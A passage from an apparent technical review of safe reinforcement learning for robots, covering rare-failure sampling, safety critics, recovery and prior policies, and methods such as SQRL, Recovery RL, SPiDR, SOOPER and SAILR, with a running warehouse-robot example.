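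ALOQ weights conditions by their real probabilities when it calculates the average, so it can pick any conditions without biasing the result. Collisions make the return jump suddenly, which a standard Gaussian process fits badly, so ALOQ also stretches and compresses the scales of its inputs.

In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target, but some angles of its first joint carried a 5% risk of breaking it. Over 20 repetitions, the median expected cost was 7.7 with ALOQ, 15.4 with random conditions and about 100 with a standard search that treated the conditions as noise. TRPO, a policy gradient method, did not find a good policy after 10,000 simulator runs. Paul and colleagues also trained a six-legged robot to walk when legs might be short or missing, and the resulting policy worked on the real robot with damaged rear legs.

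ALOQ's computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, and its search requires a fairly small number of policy parameters, so Paul and colleagues had to compress the walking robot's 36 parameters to six dimensions. The failures in their robot arm tests were also common compared with one crash in 100,000 tries. ALOQ can predict that a wall position is dangerous from results at nearby positions, but it might miss a danger confined to a tiny range of conditions because nearby results might not reveal it.

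*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies much rarer failures. The simulated four-legged robot already walked well, with a failure rate of 3.58 per 10,000. The researchers trained a network to score the risk of patches of terrain, sampled risky patches more often, and used importance weights to bring the training data roughly back to the natural mix. Six rounds of retraining lowered the failure rate to 2.43. Changing the risk score at which the robot switches from its original policy to the retrained one lowered the rate further, to 1.47, without more training. Retraining on random terrain brought the rate no lower than 3.57, but it ran for fewer rounds with different settings, so the sampling may not account for the whole difference.

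### Training without the weights

Many designers make difficult conditions more frequent without applying the weights. *Domain randomisation* trains the agent while randomly varying features such as friction or load over a wide range. For example, *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains recovery policies for simulated robots from random starting poses, some of them close to a fall. Such starts suit a policy that only takes over when a robot is in trouble. Adversarial training goes further and chooses the conditions in which the current policy does worst.

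The three approaches solve different problems:

$$\underbrace{\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}[R(\pi,e)]}_{\text{importance sampling}}\qquad\underbrace{\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim q}[R(\pi,e)]}_{\text{domain randomisation}}\qquad\underbrace{\max_\pi\ \min_e R(\pi,e)}_{\text{adversarial training}}$$

Suppose the shortcut is worth 500 points. Its value is 490 with importance sampling, −9,500 with forklifts on 1% of runs and no weights, and −999,500 with an adversary that always sends a forklift. A designer who regards crashes as unacceptable may prefer one of the two negative values, and one who doesn't know $p$ can't calculate the weights. But the robot's caution then depends on how wide a range of conditions the designer chose. Paul and colleagues point out that setting up an adversary also takes considerable prior knowledge, since the conditions have to be hard enough to teach the agent something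 but not so hard that it can't succeed.

### Missing failures, wrong probabilities and exploding weights

If the simulator contains no forklifts, its runs will never include a forklift crash, whatever the weights. Paul and colleagues suggest treating doubtful features of the simulator as environment variables. This helps when the designer knows that friction matters but not how much there is. It doesn't help with a danger nobody thought to include. Limits on how far the simulator can differ from reality give some protection, but the designer also needs some basis for setting them.

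Wrong probabilities are harder to notice. If forklifts actually cross once in 10,000 tries, the expected loss is 100 points, but the robot will still estimate 10 with a standard deviation of 1. More simulation would shrink the standard deviation without correcting the estimate. A shortcut worth 20 points would look like a gain of 10 when it actually loses 80. Frank and colleagues assume that $p$ is known and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. For the forklift, learning it would take the millions of real tries that the simulator was supposed to avoid.

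Weights can also become very large, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a gust of wind has probability 0.001 per step and the simulator raises this to 0.1. A step without a gust then has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, and a calm run of 100 steps, with no gusts at all, has a weight of about 34,000. Calm runs make up 90% of real runs but only one in 38,000 simulated ones, so the estimate is far off until a calm run appears, and then that run dominates it. Paul and colleagues say that, for this reason, OFFER is stable only when the environment variables affect just the start of a run.

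Uneven weights make the data less informative, even when none of the weights is extremely large. He and colleagues used importance sampling to test a real robot arm, and their 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44, so they were about as informative as 12 equally weighted trials.

Concentrating training on rare conditions also gives the agent less practice in ordinary ones, and reweighting the runs cannot make up for ordinary runs it never had. In two simulated benchmarks where robot arms learned from demonstrations, He and colleagues found that policies retrained on risky scenes failed more often overall than the originals, 2.13% against 1.87% in one benchmark and 16.3% against 14.4% in the other. They therefore used the retrained policy only when the risk score was high and kept the original for ordinary scenes, which lowered the failure rates to 1.40% and 13.3%.

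## Learning a failure predictor in one task and reusing it in another

The edge of a loading dock is equally dangerous to a warehouse robot whether it is carrying parcels or sweeping the floor. A network that learned to predict falls in the first job could therefore predict them in the second, before the robot has fallen there. The network can be trained on falls that do little harm, such as those in a simulator or a padded room.

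### The safety critic

A *safety critic* is a learned function $Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of a later failure if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other, and suppose that a failure ends the episode. Then

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

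where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is a discount factor. Training moves the estimate on the left towards the value on the right. A fall first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, until the warning reaches back to a point where the robot can still turn round.

A safety critic scores actions as well as states, unlike the fear model, so at the edge of the dock a step forward might score 0.9 and a step back 0.01. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=1$, these scores are probabilities of falling, but with $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$, a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps scores 0.08.

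Like the fear model, the critic needs examples of failure. If the data contain none, $I(s)$ is always 0, and for any discount below 1 the equation's only solution is zero risk for every action.

A trained critic can act as a blocker. The designer picks a threshold ε, and the agent drops every action with a higher score:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

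Suppose the robot's policy goes forward half the time, left 30% of the time and right 20%, with estimated risks of 12%, 3% and 1%. A risk threshold of 5% rules out going forward, so the robot goes left 60% of the time and right 40%.

### SQRL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method based on this rule. In pre-training, the agent and the critic learn together on an easier version of the task, in an environment where failures are tolerable. In fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task with the mask applied from the first step.

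The critic's estimate for an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Early in pre-training, the robot moves at random, so even a careful step along the dock is often followed by a fall. A critic trained on that data would rate the step as dangerous, although a robot that stayed careful could take it safely. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the mask was already on, so that its estimates describe a robot that keeps avoiding the actions the critic rejects.

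This is circular, because the mask depends on the critic. At the start of training, the critic overestimated the risk of failure so much that the mask excluded most safe actions as well. In practice, the researchers drew $a'$ in the Bellman equation from the unmasked policy, which departs from their theory. They also made the agent favour actions just under the threshold, so that the critic would learn where the boundary lies. They tuned ε and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ during pre-training too, because testing different settings on the real task would cause failures.

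During fine-tuning, a Lagrangian penalty discourages the policy from proposing actions that the mask would remove. If the mask removes every sampled action, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Doing so usually steadied the robot, but it then earned little reward for the rest of the episode.

The three tests all ran in simulation. SAC is the same learning algorithm without a safety critic, and it had the same pre-training.

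| Task in fine-tuning | Failures during fine-tuning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation: cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits, or go the long way round | 1% | High, as with every method tested |
| Four-legged robot: run at 0.4 m/s after pre-training at 0.3 m/s | About 5%, against about 15% for SAC | Higher than SAC |
| Five-fingered hand: turn a cube further than in pre-training | Fewest drops of any method | Good, but lower than SAC |

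The four-legged robot trained for 500,000 steps in episodes of at most 500, so a 5% failure rate means at least 50 falls. That is a large improvement on SAC, but 50 falls might still destroy an expensive robot. In the navigation task, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent take the bridge instead of walking around the lava.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy in fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability within ε, under four assumptions:

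- The critic's estimates are exact.
- Every safe state offers an action that can lead to another safe state.
- Pre-training covered all the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
- Any step that can lead to failure does so with a probability greater than ε.

They use these assumptions for the proof and do not claim that their experiments meet them. The fourth assumes that there are no rare failures. At the default ε of 0.1, it excludes the forklift on the shortcut and anything else that goes wrong less than one time in ten. The exact critic in the first assumption measures risk under the pre-training dynamics, so the proof covers a new reward but not a change in dynamics, such as a more slippery floor. The discount weakens the result further, because at the default $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ of 0.7, a robot that has leaned too far and will hit the ground in seven steps still has a discounted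 risk below the threshold.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without a pre-training task. Their critic learns during the real task, from a signal that marks failures, and it deliberately errs on the high side. It minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q_C]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_C-y)^2\big]$$

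where $y$ is the usual Bellman target and $D$ is the replay buffer. The first part raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. If the critic were a table, the minimum would be

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_D$ is how often the action appears in the data for that state. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, an action that the policy now takes twice as often as before gets an extra 0.5 of risk. An action it takes as often as before gets nothing extra, and one it takes half as often loses 0.25. So the method is cautious about new habits, and the estimates are too high only on average over the actions the policy currently prefers.

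The agent draws up to 100 actions and looks for one with a risk below a threshold that changes as training goes on:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big)$$

Here χ is the failure probability the designer will accept per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a previous rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous rate was over the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the agent takes the lowest-risk action it has sampled.

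The guarantee extends the one for constrained policy optimisation (CPO). With high probability, each new policy satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{failure}]\le\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ζ is the sampling error in $\hat V_C$, Δ is the average overestimate, and η and $\epsilon_C$ play the same roles as η and ε in the CPO bound. A large enough Δ cancels the last term and keeps the failure probability under χ. At the settings in the experiments, and ignoring ζ, Δ has to be at least 14 times $\epsilon_C$. But the only value of $\epsilon_C$ that Bharadhwaj and colleagues can assume before an update is its maximum, 2, which would require an overestimate of 28 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The bound may well hold for a particular update, but nobody can know that in advance.

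According to the paper, the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate, and an agent that learns about danger purely from its own experience cannot avoid failure entirely. Even with χ set to 0, there were quite a few failures, and average failures took about 500 episodes to fall below the chosen limits.

Across five simulated tasks with cars, robot arms and a four-legged robot, the method failed up to 50% less often than earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or better rewards. CPO also got close to zero failures, but much later in training. The walking task was so hard that every method had to start from a controller that could already stand. In the car task, adding 1,000 examples before training, each labelled as safe or unsafe, reduced failures considerably.

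### Handing control to a recovery policy

A mask can only choose among actions that the task policy proposes, and a policy bent on reaching the far side of the dock may propose nothing useful once the robot starts to tip. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore train two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety. The recovery policy ignores the reward and picks whatever action the critic rates as safest. At each step, the agent follows

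$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a_{\text{task}})\le\epsilon\\ a_{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the recovery policy takes over, the agent stores the outcome under the action that the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes a step off the dock and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that proposing that step moves the robot backwards. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

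The critic and the recovery policy both train beforehand on recorded steps that include failures. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected this data by repeatedly steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks of lifting a block out of a group without toppling any, they ran a simple controller and added noise near the blocks. The last test used a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles.

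| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Share of later violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | – |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | – |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

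The last column separates two kinds of mistake. When a block toppled, the critic had nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the fall or had taken over too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active when a violation happened, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time, and a better recovery policy would not have helped. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor when it does detect danger.

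Their main result is that Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to each count, was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and three times on the surgical robot. Most of the rival methods, including a version of SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so the comparison tests how best to use one. But a higher ratio doesn't always mean fewer violations. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores 9.2, and one with 200 successes and 20 violations scores 9.6. In separate counts for the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did have more successes and fewer violations than any rival, at least when the recovery policy could plan ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.

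Recovery RL has no formal guarantee when the dynamics are unknown. It assumes that someone can supply recorded failures from the environment and that the recovery policy can return the agent to safety. In the block-lifting task, skipping the pre-training hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards. The method still did well in that task with 1,000 recorded steps, which would include only about 18 violations if the share of violations were the same as in the full dataset.

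### A safety policy that ignores the goal

A robot needs much the same balancing skill wherever it is going. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use this similarity to prepare for many goals at once. They first train a safety policy only to return to a stable region, such as a pole standing nearly upright, and stay there. They then freeze this policy and train a second one to reach any position it is given, with the safety policy available to take over.

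Two predictors determine when to switch policies. One estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to get back to the stable region, and the other estimates how close the agent will come to a failure on the way. Both predict a range of outcomes, and the switch uses the average of the worst 10%. In a version of Cart-Pole where the cart must also travel to a target, the safety policy takes over when it would need more than 70 steps to recover, or when the agent is about to come too close to a limit. The other policy regains control once the safety policy would need no more than 30 steps to recover after the other policy's action.

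In the worst of 12 Cart-Pole runs, the agent made 27 mistakes over 500,000 steps of exploration. In the worst of nine runs with a simulated drone, it made seven in a million steps. Some runs had no mistakes, while an ordinary agent made far more. With the safety policy, the cart reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent, partly because the policy kept it away from targets near the ends of the track. Lowering both thresholds to 30 removed all mistakes but left most targets out of reach.

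The results varied with the pre-training. One of the four Cart-Pole safety policies led to no mistakes in three runs, and another led to more than 25 in one run. In every Cart-Pole failure, the safety policy had already taken over, but too late. In a typical case, the predictors' outputs differed sharply just beforehand, which suggests that the agent had seldom visited those states in pre-training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues offer no guarantee, and they assume that the dynamics are the same everywhere and that the agent can measure its distance from failure. Both phases ran in the same simulator, so the tests did not include a sim-to-real gap.

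### When a 2% risk is really 10%

Suppose the warehouse robot's critic learned on dry concrete, where a quick turn beside the dock has a 2% risk of a fall. The critic blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5%, so it allows the turn. In a new warehouse with a polished floor, the same turn has a 10% risk, but the critic still estimates 2%. It therefore allows a turn that an accurate critic would block, and the robot is no safer on that turn than it would be without a critic. Over 1,000 turns, the robot falls about 100 times instead of the predicted 20.

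A threshold of 1% would have blocked the turn. But the designer would have to know that the new floor makes turning five times as dangerous, and the lower threshold would also block many actions that are safe enough. The robot could instead discover the higher risk from its own falls. If the risk were 2%, the probability of three or more falls in the first 20 turns would be under 1%, so that many falls would be good evidence that the critic is wrong, but the robot would have to fall three times to get that evidence.

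Overestimating the risk does less damage than underestimating it, but the error can last longer. If the critic estimates a 10% chance of failure and the truth is 2%, the robot never tries the turn and gets no direct evidence that it is safe. Experience with similar actions can still correct the estimate. When Srinivasan and colleagues kept training the critic during fine-tuning, the four-legged robot earned much more reward because the critic became less pessimistic.

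A polished floor, a heavier load or a worn motor changes the *dynamics*, meaning what happens after a given action. The critic's estimate then goes wrong even if the robot has made that turn thousands of times. Deliberate overestimation gives little protection here, because the extra risk added to the estimate depends on how much the policy has changed, which the floor doesn't affect. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a change of dynamics by giving the four-legged robot 25% more friction underfoot, but a slippery floor would probably have been a harder test.

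The same error can also arise on the old floor, if the new task changes what the robot does next. The 2% estimate assumes that after one quick turn the robot moves away from the dock, as it did in the old task. If the new task needs five quick turns in a row, each with a 2% risk, the total is

$$1-0.98^5\approx 0.096$$

or almost 10%. The critic passes all five turns because it assumes each time that the risky part is about to end.

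The estimate can also be wrong because the robot has never been in a similar state. This is easier to avoid if the critic's inputs mean the same thing in every environment. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024), in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, trained a classifier to spot states from which an agent might hit a moving obstacle within two steps. Its inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the directions the agent and the obstacle were facing, none of which depends on the map. They trained the classifier on one small grid, with an accuracy of 92%, and used it to trigger a hand-written evasive policy on three larger ones. The agent had significantly fewer collisions on the larger grids with this method than without it.

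Ju and colleagues (2026) treat a change in dynamics between training and reuse as a central problem. They compared a critic that scores states and actions together with one that scores only states and relies on a fixed model of the robot to predict where each action leads. When the dynamics changed, the model's predictions were wrong, and the state-only critic did clearly worse than the state-action critic, although both had learned their risk estimates under the old dynamics.

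*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) reuses a policy from the old task as a teacher. In a lane-changing task, the teacher intervened when the situation became unsafe, and its influence on learning grew with the weight on the safety constraint. This reduced safety costs with little effect on efficiency.

Transfer does not always help. In one test, the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) starts a safe learning algorithm from a policy trained without any constraint. It reports a benefit for a simulated walker on a path, but not for a humanoid with a height constraint. The safety guarantee of Anisimov and colleagues does not extend to the new task. Some other methods, such as *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), fall back on a cautious policy when their model is uncertain, while others train a blocker on human decisions.

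### Failures that the headline results leave out

The 1% and 5% failure rates for SQRL cover only fine-tuning. Pre-training took another 50,000 steps in the navigation task, 500,000 with the four-legged robot and a million with the hand. Srinivasan and colleagues plot the failure rates for this phase but do not give the total number of failures. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also leave pre-training, which lasted 2 million and 2.5 million steps, out of their counts of 27 and seven mistakes. There must have been many mistakes in that phase, because it began with 5,000 random steps and random actions lead to failure in both environments.

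Thananjeyan and colleagues do report how many steps in their recordings contain a violation, 7,121 in simulation and 649 on the surgical robot. A single collision may span several of these steps, and the researchers argue that failures under human control do less harm than those of an agent exploring freely. But the 649 steps happened on real hardware, and the comparison of successes and violations leaves them out.

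Whether pre-training reduces the total depends on how often the critic gets used. Let $F_{\text{pre}}$ be the failures in pre-training, and let $F_{\text{with}}$ and $F_{\text{without}}$ be the failures in each later task with and without the critic. Pre-training pays off after $K$ tasks if

$$K>\frac{F_{\text{pre}}}{F_{\text{without}}-F_{\text{with}}}$$

If pre-training causes 500 falls and the critic then reduces the falls per task from 150 to 50, it must be used in more than five tasks to reduce the total number of falls. Pre-training in a simulator makes $F_{\text{pre}}$ effectively zero, but the simulator's dynamics differ from the real robot's, so the critic can estimate a 10% risk as 2%. Pre-training on the real robot avoids most of that error, but the robot physically falls during pre-training.

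Robots that share a record of their failures can avoid repeating one another's. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) stores each catastrophic action, and the state in which it happened, in a table that blocks every agent from repeating it in any task. In a small grid world with lava, this led to fewer catastrophes and higher rewards than several safe learning methods. The table never blocks a safe action, provided that someone correctly identifies which action caused each catastrophe. But it can't generalise, so each mistake has to happen once before the table can block it, and the table only helps if agents meet exactly the same states again. If the thousand warehouse robots shared such a table, it would block the shortcut for all of them after the first crash there, which would happen after about 100 tries per robot.

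## Starting from a cautious policy trained in simulation

A failure predictor can flag a risky action, but the robot still needs something safer to do. One option is to follow a *prior policy*, a cautious policy available before real-world learning starts. The warehouse robot's prior policy might walk slowly and stay two metres from the dock. It delivers fewer parcels than a good policy would, but the robot can use it to finish the trip when a faster policy gets into danger.

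Prior policies are often trained in simulation, but they have to be safe on a real robot, which never behaves exactly like the simulated one.

### Allowing for the sim-to-real gap in advance

Domain randomisation usually keeps the average cost across all the randomised versions of the simulator within budget, but the real robot may do worse than the average. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive a limit on how much worse:

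$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat p_\xi,p^*)\big]$$

Here $C$ is expected discounted cost and ξ stands for the simulator's settings. $D$ is the average distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the real one, over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L$ measures how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99 and $L$ = 1 per metre, an average error of one millimetre per step adds up to 0.099, nearly all of a budget of 0.1.

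Nobody can calculate $D$ without real data, so SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators. At each training step, it tries the same action in several randomised simulators, measures the variance of the resulting states, and adds a multiple of this variance to the cost. For example, the policy learns to avoid fast turns whose outcome depends heavily on friction. Eight simulators were enough in the tests and slowed training only slightly. The proof requires a limit on the sim-to-real gap and a suitable multiplier. The choice of multiplier depends on quantities that can be known only from real data.

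As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all its trials without falling. With RAMU, a rival method run at its default settings, the robot followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

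But the simulators' predictions can agree and all be wrong. If every simulated floor is dry, the predictions will agree about a turn that would be disastrous on oil, and the penalty will be close to zero. According to As and colleagues, disagreement is most useful when reality lies near the simulated range. In one test outside that range, they trained a simulated race car without some of the effects present in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within budget.

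### How SOOPER decides when to switch

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which starts with a prior policy and learns a better one on the real robot. The paper's experiments in simulation use priors trained with SPiDR.

SOOPER first learns a model of the robot's dynamics, with a predicted next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. Any dynamics $f$ that stay within the error range count as plausible:

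$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the range. Before any real episodes, $\mu_0$ can be the simulator and the range can be a limit on the sim-to-real gap. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty.

It then estimates the cost of taking an action and following the prior policy from then on. The safest estimate would be the highest cost under any plausible model, but that is too hard to compute. SOOPER uses the predicted dynamics and charges extra for uncertainty:

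$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(c_k+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

If λ is large enough, this is at least as high as the worst plausible cost. At step $t$, the robot may take the learned policy's action $a_t$ only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. In other words, an action passes if the prior policy could take over straight afterwards and still be expected to finish within budget. The robot can therefore go to places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could get it back cheaply enough.

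Suppose the warehouse robot gets one penalty point for every step it spends too close to the dock edge, and its budget is five discounted points, with γ = 0.99. At step 50 it has used two points, and the learned policy proposes cutting a corner. The table shows the decision at this step and in a later episode, when the robot has more data about the corner.

| | Now | With more data |
|---|---|---|
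| Discounted cost so far | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Predicted cost from here on | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Extra charge for uncertainty | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Pessimistic cost | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Pessimistic cost × 0.99⁵⁰ | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Total, against a budget of 5 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Policy in control | Prior | Learned |

The corner is just as risky in the second column, but the uncertainty charge no longer takes the total over budget.

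### Planning in the learned model

The learned policy trains on simulated episodes inside the learned model. An episode ends whenever the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the learned policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior would earn from there. If cutting the corner triggers a switch after which the prior would earn 20 points, while a wider turn avoids the switch and earns 30, the learned policy learns to take the wider turn. Because the switch enforces the budget, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the policy.

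SOOPER also adds a reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without this reward, the robot might never gather the data that would make the corner acceptable. After each real episode, SOOPER updates the model, recalculates the pessimistic cost and retrains the policy. In two tasks, the researchers let simulated episodes continue past the switch, and costs remained high because nothing in training discouraged the policy from triggering the switch.

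### What the theorems promise

SOOPER's safety theorem says that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode. It depends on three main assumptions:

- The uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the real dynamics stay inside the plausible range.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how sharply. The dynamics must also be simple enough to learn from limited data, with Gaussian noise.
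- The prior policy meets the budget under every model in the initial range. From any state, it must also incur no more expected cost than the best policy that meets the budget.

The smoothness assumption is awkward for a loading dock, where one more centimetre can turn a normal step into a fall.

The second theorem bounds *regret*, the total reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that meets the budget. Over $N$ episodes, regret grows at most in proportion to $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the limit on total loss tenfold and cut the limit on average loss per episode to a tenth. The theorem guarantees that the average loss shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of $N$. Regret includes reward lost during training, so a robot can't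 meet the bound by performing badly for most of training and improving only at the end.

The safety theorem is harder to trust when the cost is a rare fall. Suppose the budget is 0.01 falls, the prior policy never falls, and the learned policy wants to make a series of quick turns, each with a 0.9% risk. The first turn passes because 0.009 is less than 0.01. If the robot stays upright, its cost so far is still zero, so the next turn passes too. After 50 turns, the probability of a fall is

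$$1-0.991^{50}\approx 0.36$$

Even if the turns come at consecutive steps from the start and later falls count for less, the expected cost is about 0.3, 30 times the budget. The switching rule fails in the same way as the critic that approved five 2% turns in a row. A version of this example with a smooth cost seems to meet all the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem probably needs another condition, such as a limit on how much the cost can vary by chance. Adding the predicted risk of past turns to the running total would stop the robot after the first turn. The problem should be smaller when costs build up gradually, as they do in many of SOOPER's tests.

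### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The researchers tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks from two benchmark suites and a race-car simulator. They trained the prior policies under altered dynamics, such as different motor strengths or pole lengths, and then let the agents learn under the true ones. For the race car, the simulator used to train the prior policy left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

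The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method that also uses a backup policy, and with two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method. Every method started from the same prior policy. Over five runs per task, SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as every other method that also stayed within budget. The reported costs are averages over batches of 128 episodes, so individual episodes can exceed the budget even when the average does not.

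In another test, the prior policy also sped up learning. The researchers made the goal in a navigation task harder to find by halving its radius. SOOPER learned to reach the goal when its learned policy started as a copy of the prior, but not within 200 episodes when that policy started from scratch. With a hand-written backup that only braked, SOOPER also kept the cost within budget but learned more slowly.

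The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received 60 commands per second, and delays in its motors and position measurements made it harder to control. Its prior policy came from a simulator based on physical equations. In five separate training runs, the car stayed within its safety budget throughout and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. The amount of budget used by hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently and still stay within budget.

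SOOPER also worked with a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of in the simulator. But the recording came from drives that used the simulator-trained policy, so the simulator still helped make the first real drives safe.

### Comparing each action with the backup

SAILR comes from Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Its backup policy μ takes over when a proposed action is more dangerous than the backup by more than a margin η:

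$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the probability of failure if the backup takes over after action $a$, and $Q(s,\mu)$ is the same estimate if the backup acts immediately. Suppose the robot is already tipping, with a 62% chance of falling if it takes the proposed step and a 60% chance if the backup acts immediately. A safety critic with a 5% threshold would block the step. SAILR with a margin of 0.05 allows it, because the backup would reduce the probability of falling by only 0.02.

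These small differences can add up over an episode. With the backup available, SAILR's failure probability is at most the backup's estimated failure probability plus $(\eta+\sigma)/(1-\gamma)$, where σ allows for errors in $Q$. With γ = 0.99 and no errors, a margin of η = 0.001 adds at most 0.1. Wagener and colleagues used a margin of 0.08 in one experiment, which adds 8 and makes the bound uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1.

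SOOPER's safety theorem covers a learned policy that can still fall back on the prior policy. SAILR is meant to train a policy that stays safe after the designer removes the backup. Each time the backup intervenes during training, SAILR penalises the policy and ends the episode. In simulated tests with a point robot and a running half-cheetah, SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than constrained policy optimisation, a Lagrangian method and a conservative safety critic.

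One version of SAILR shows why training failures and the crash rate need separate measurements. This version, which planned only one step ahead, prevented every violation while the half-cheetah trained, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without SAILR. Wagener and colleagues think the cheetah probably reached states where every action would trigger the backup, so the policy could not learn a safe alternative there. A version that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe final policies.

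### Exploring within a set of safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) starts with a set of policies known to be safe and tries to enlarge it. In the first phase, the agent ignores the task reward and chooses the safe policy from which it expects to learn most about the dynamics. As its uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify as safe. In the second phase, it searches these policies for the one with the highest reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never find the best policy, because that policy may lie outside the initial set and pursuing reward may not lead the agent to collect the data needed to show that the policy is safe.

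ActSafe's theorem guarantees safety in every episode and a nearly optimal policy after finitely many episodes. But that number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more. On two small simulated tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that ignored model uncertainty did. On harder tasks with camera images, ActSafe's low safety costs exclude an initial warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behavior.

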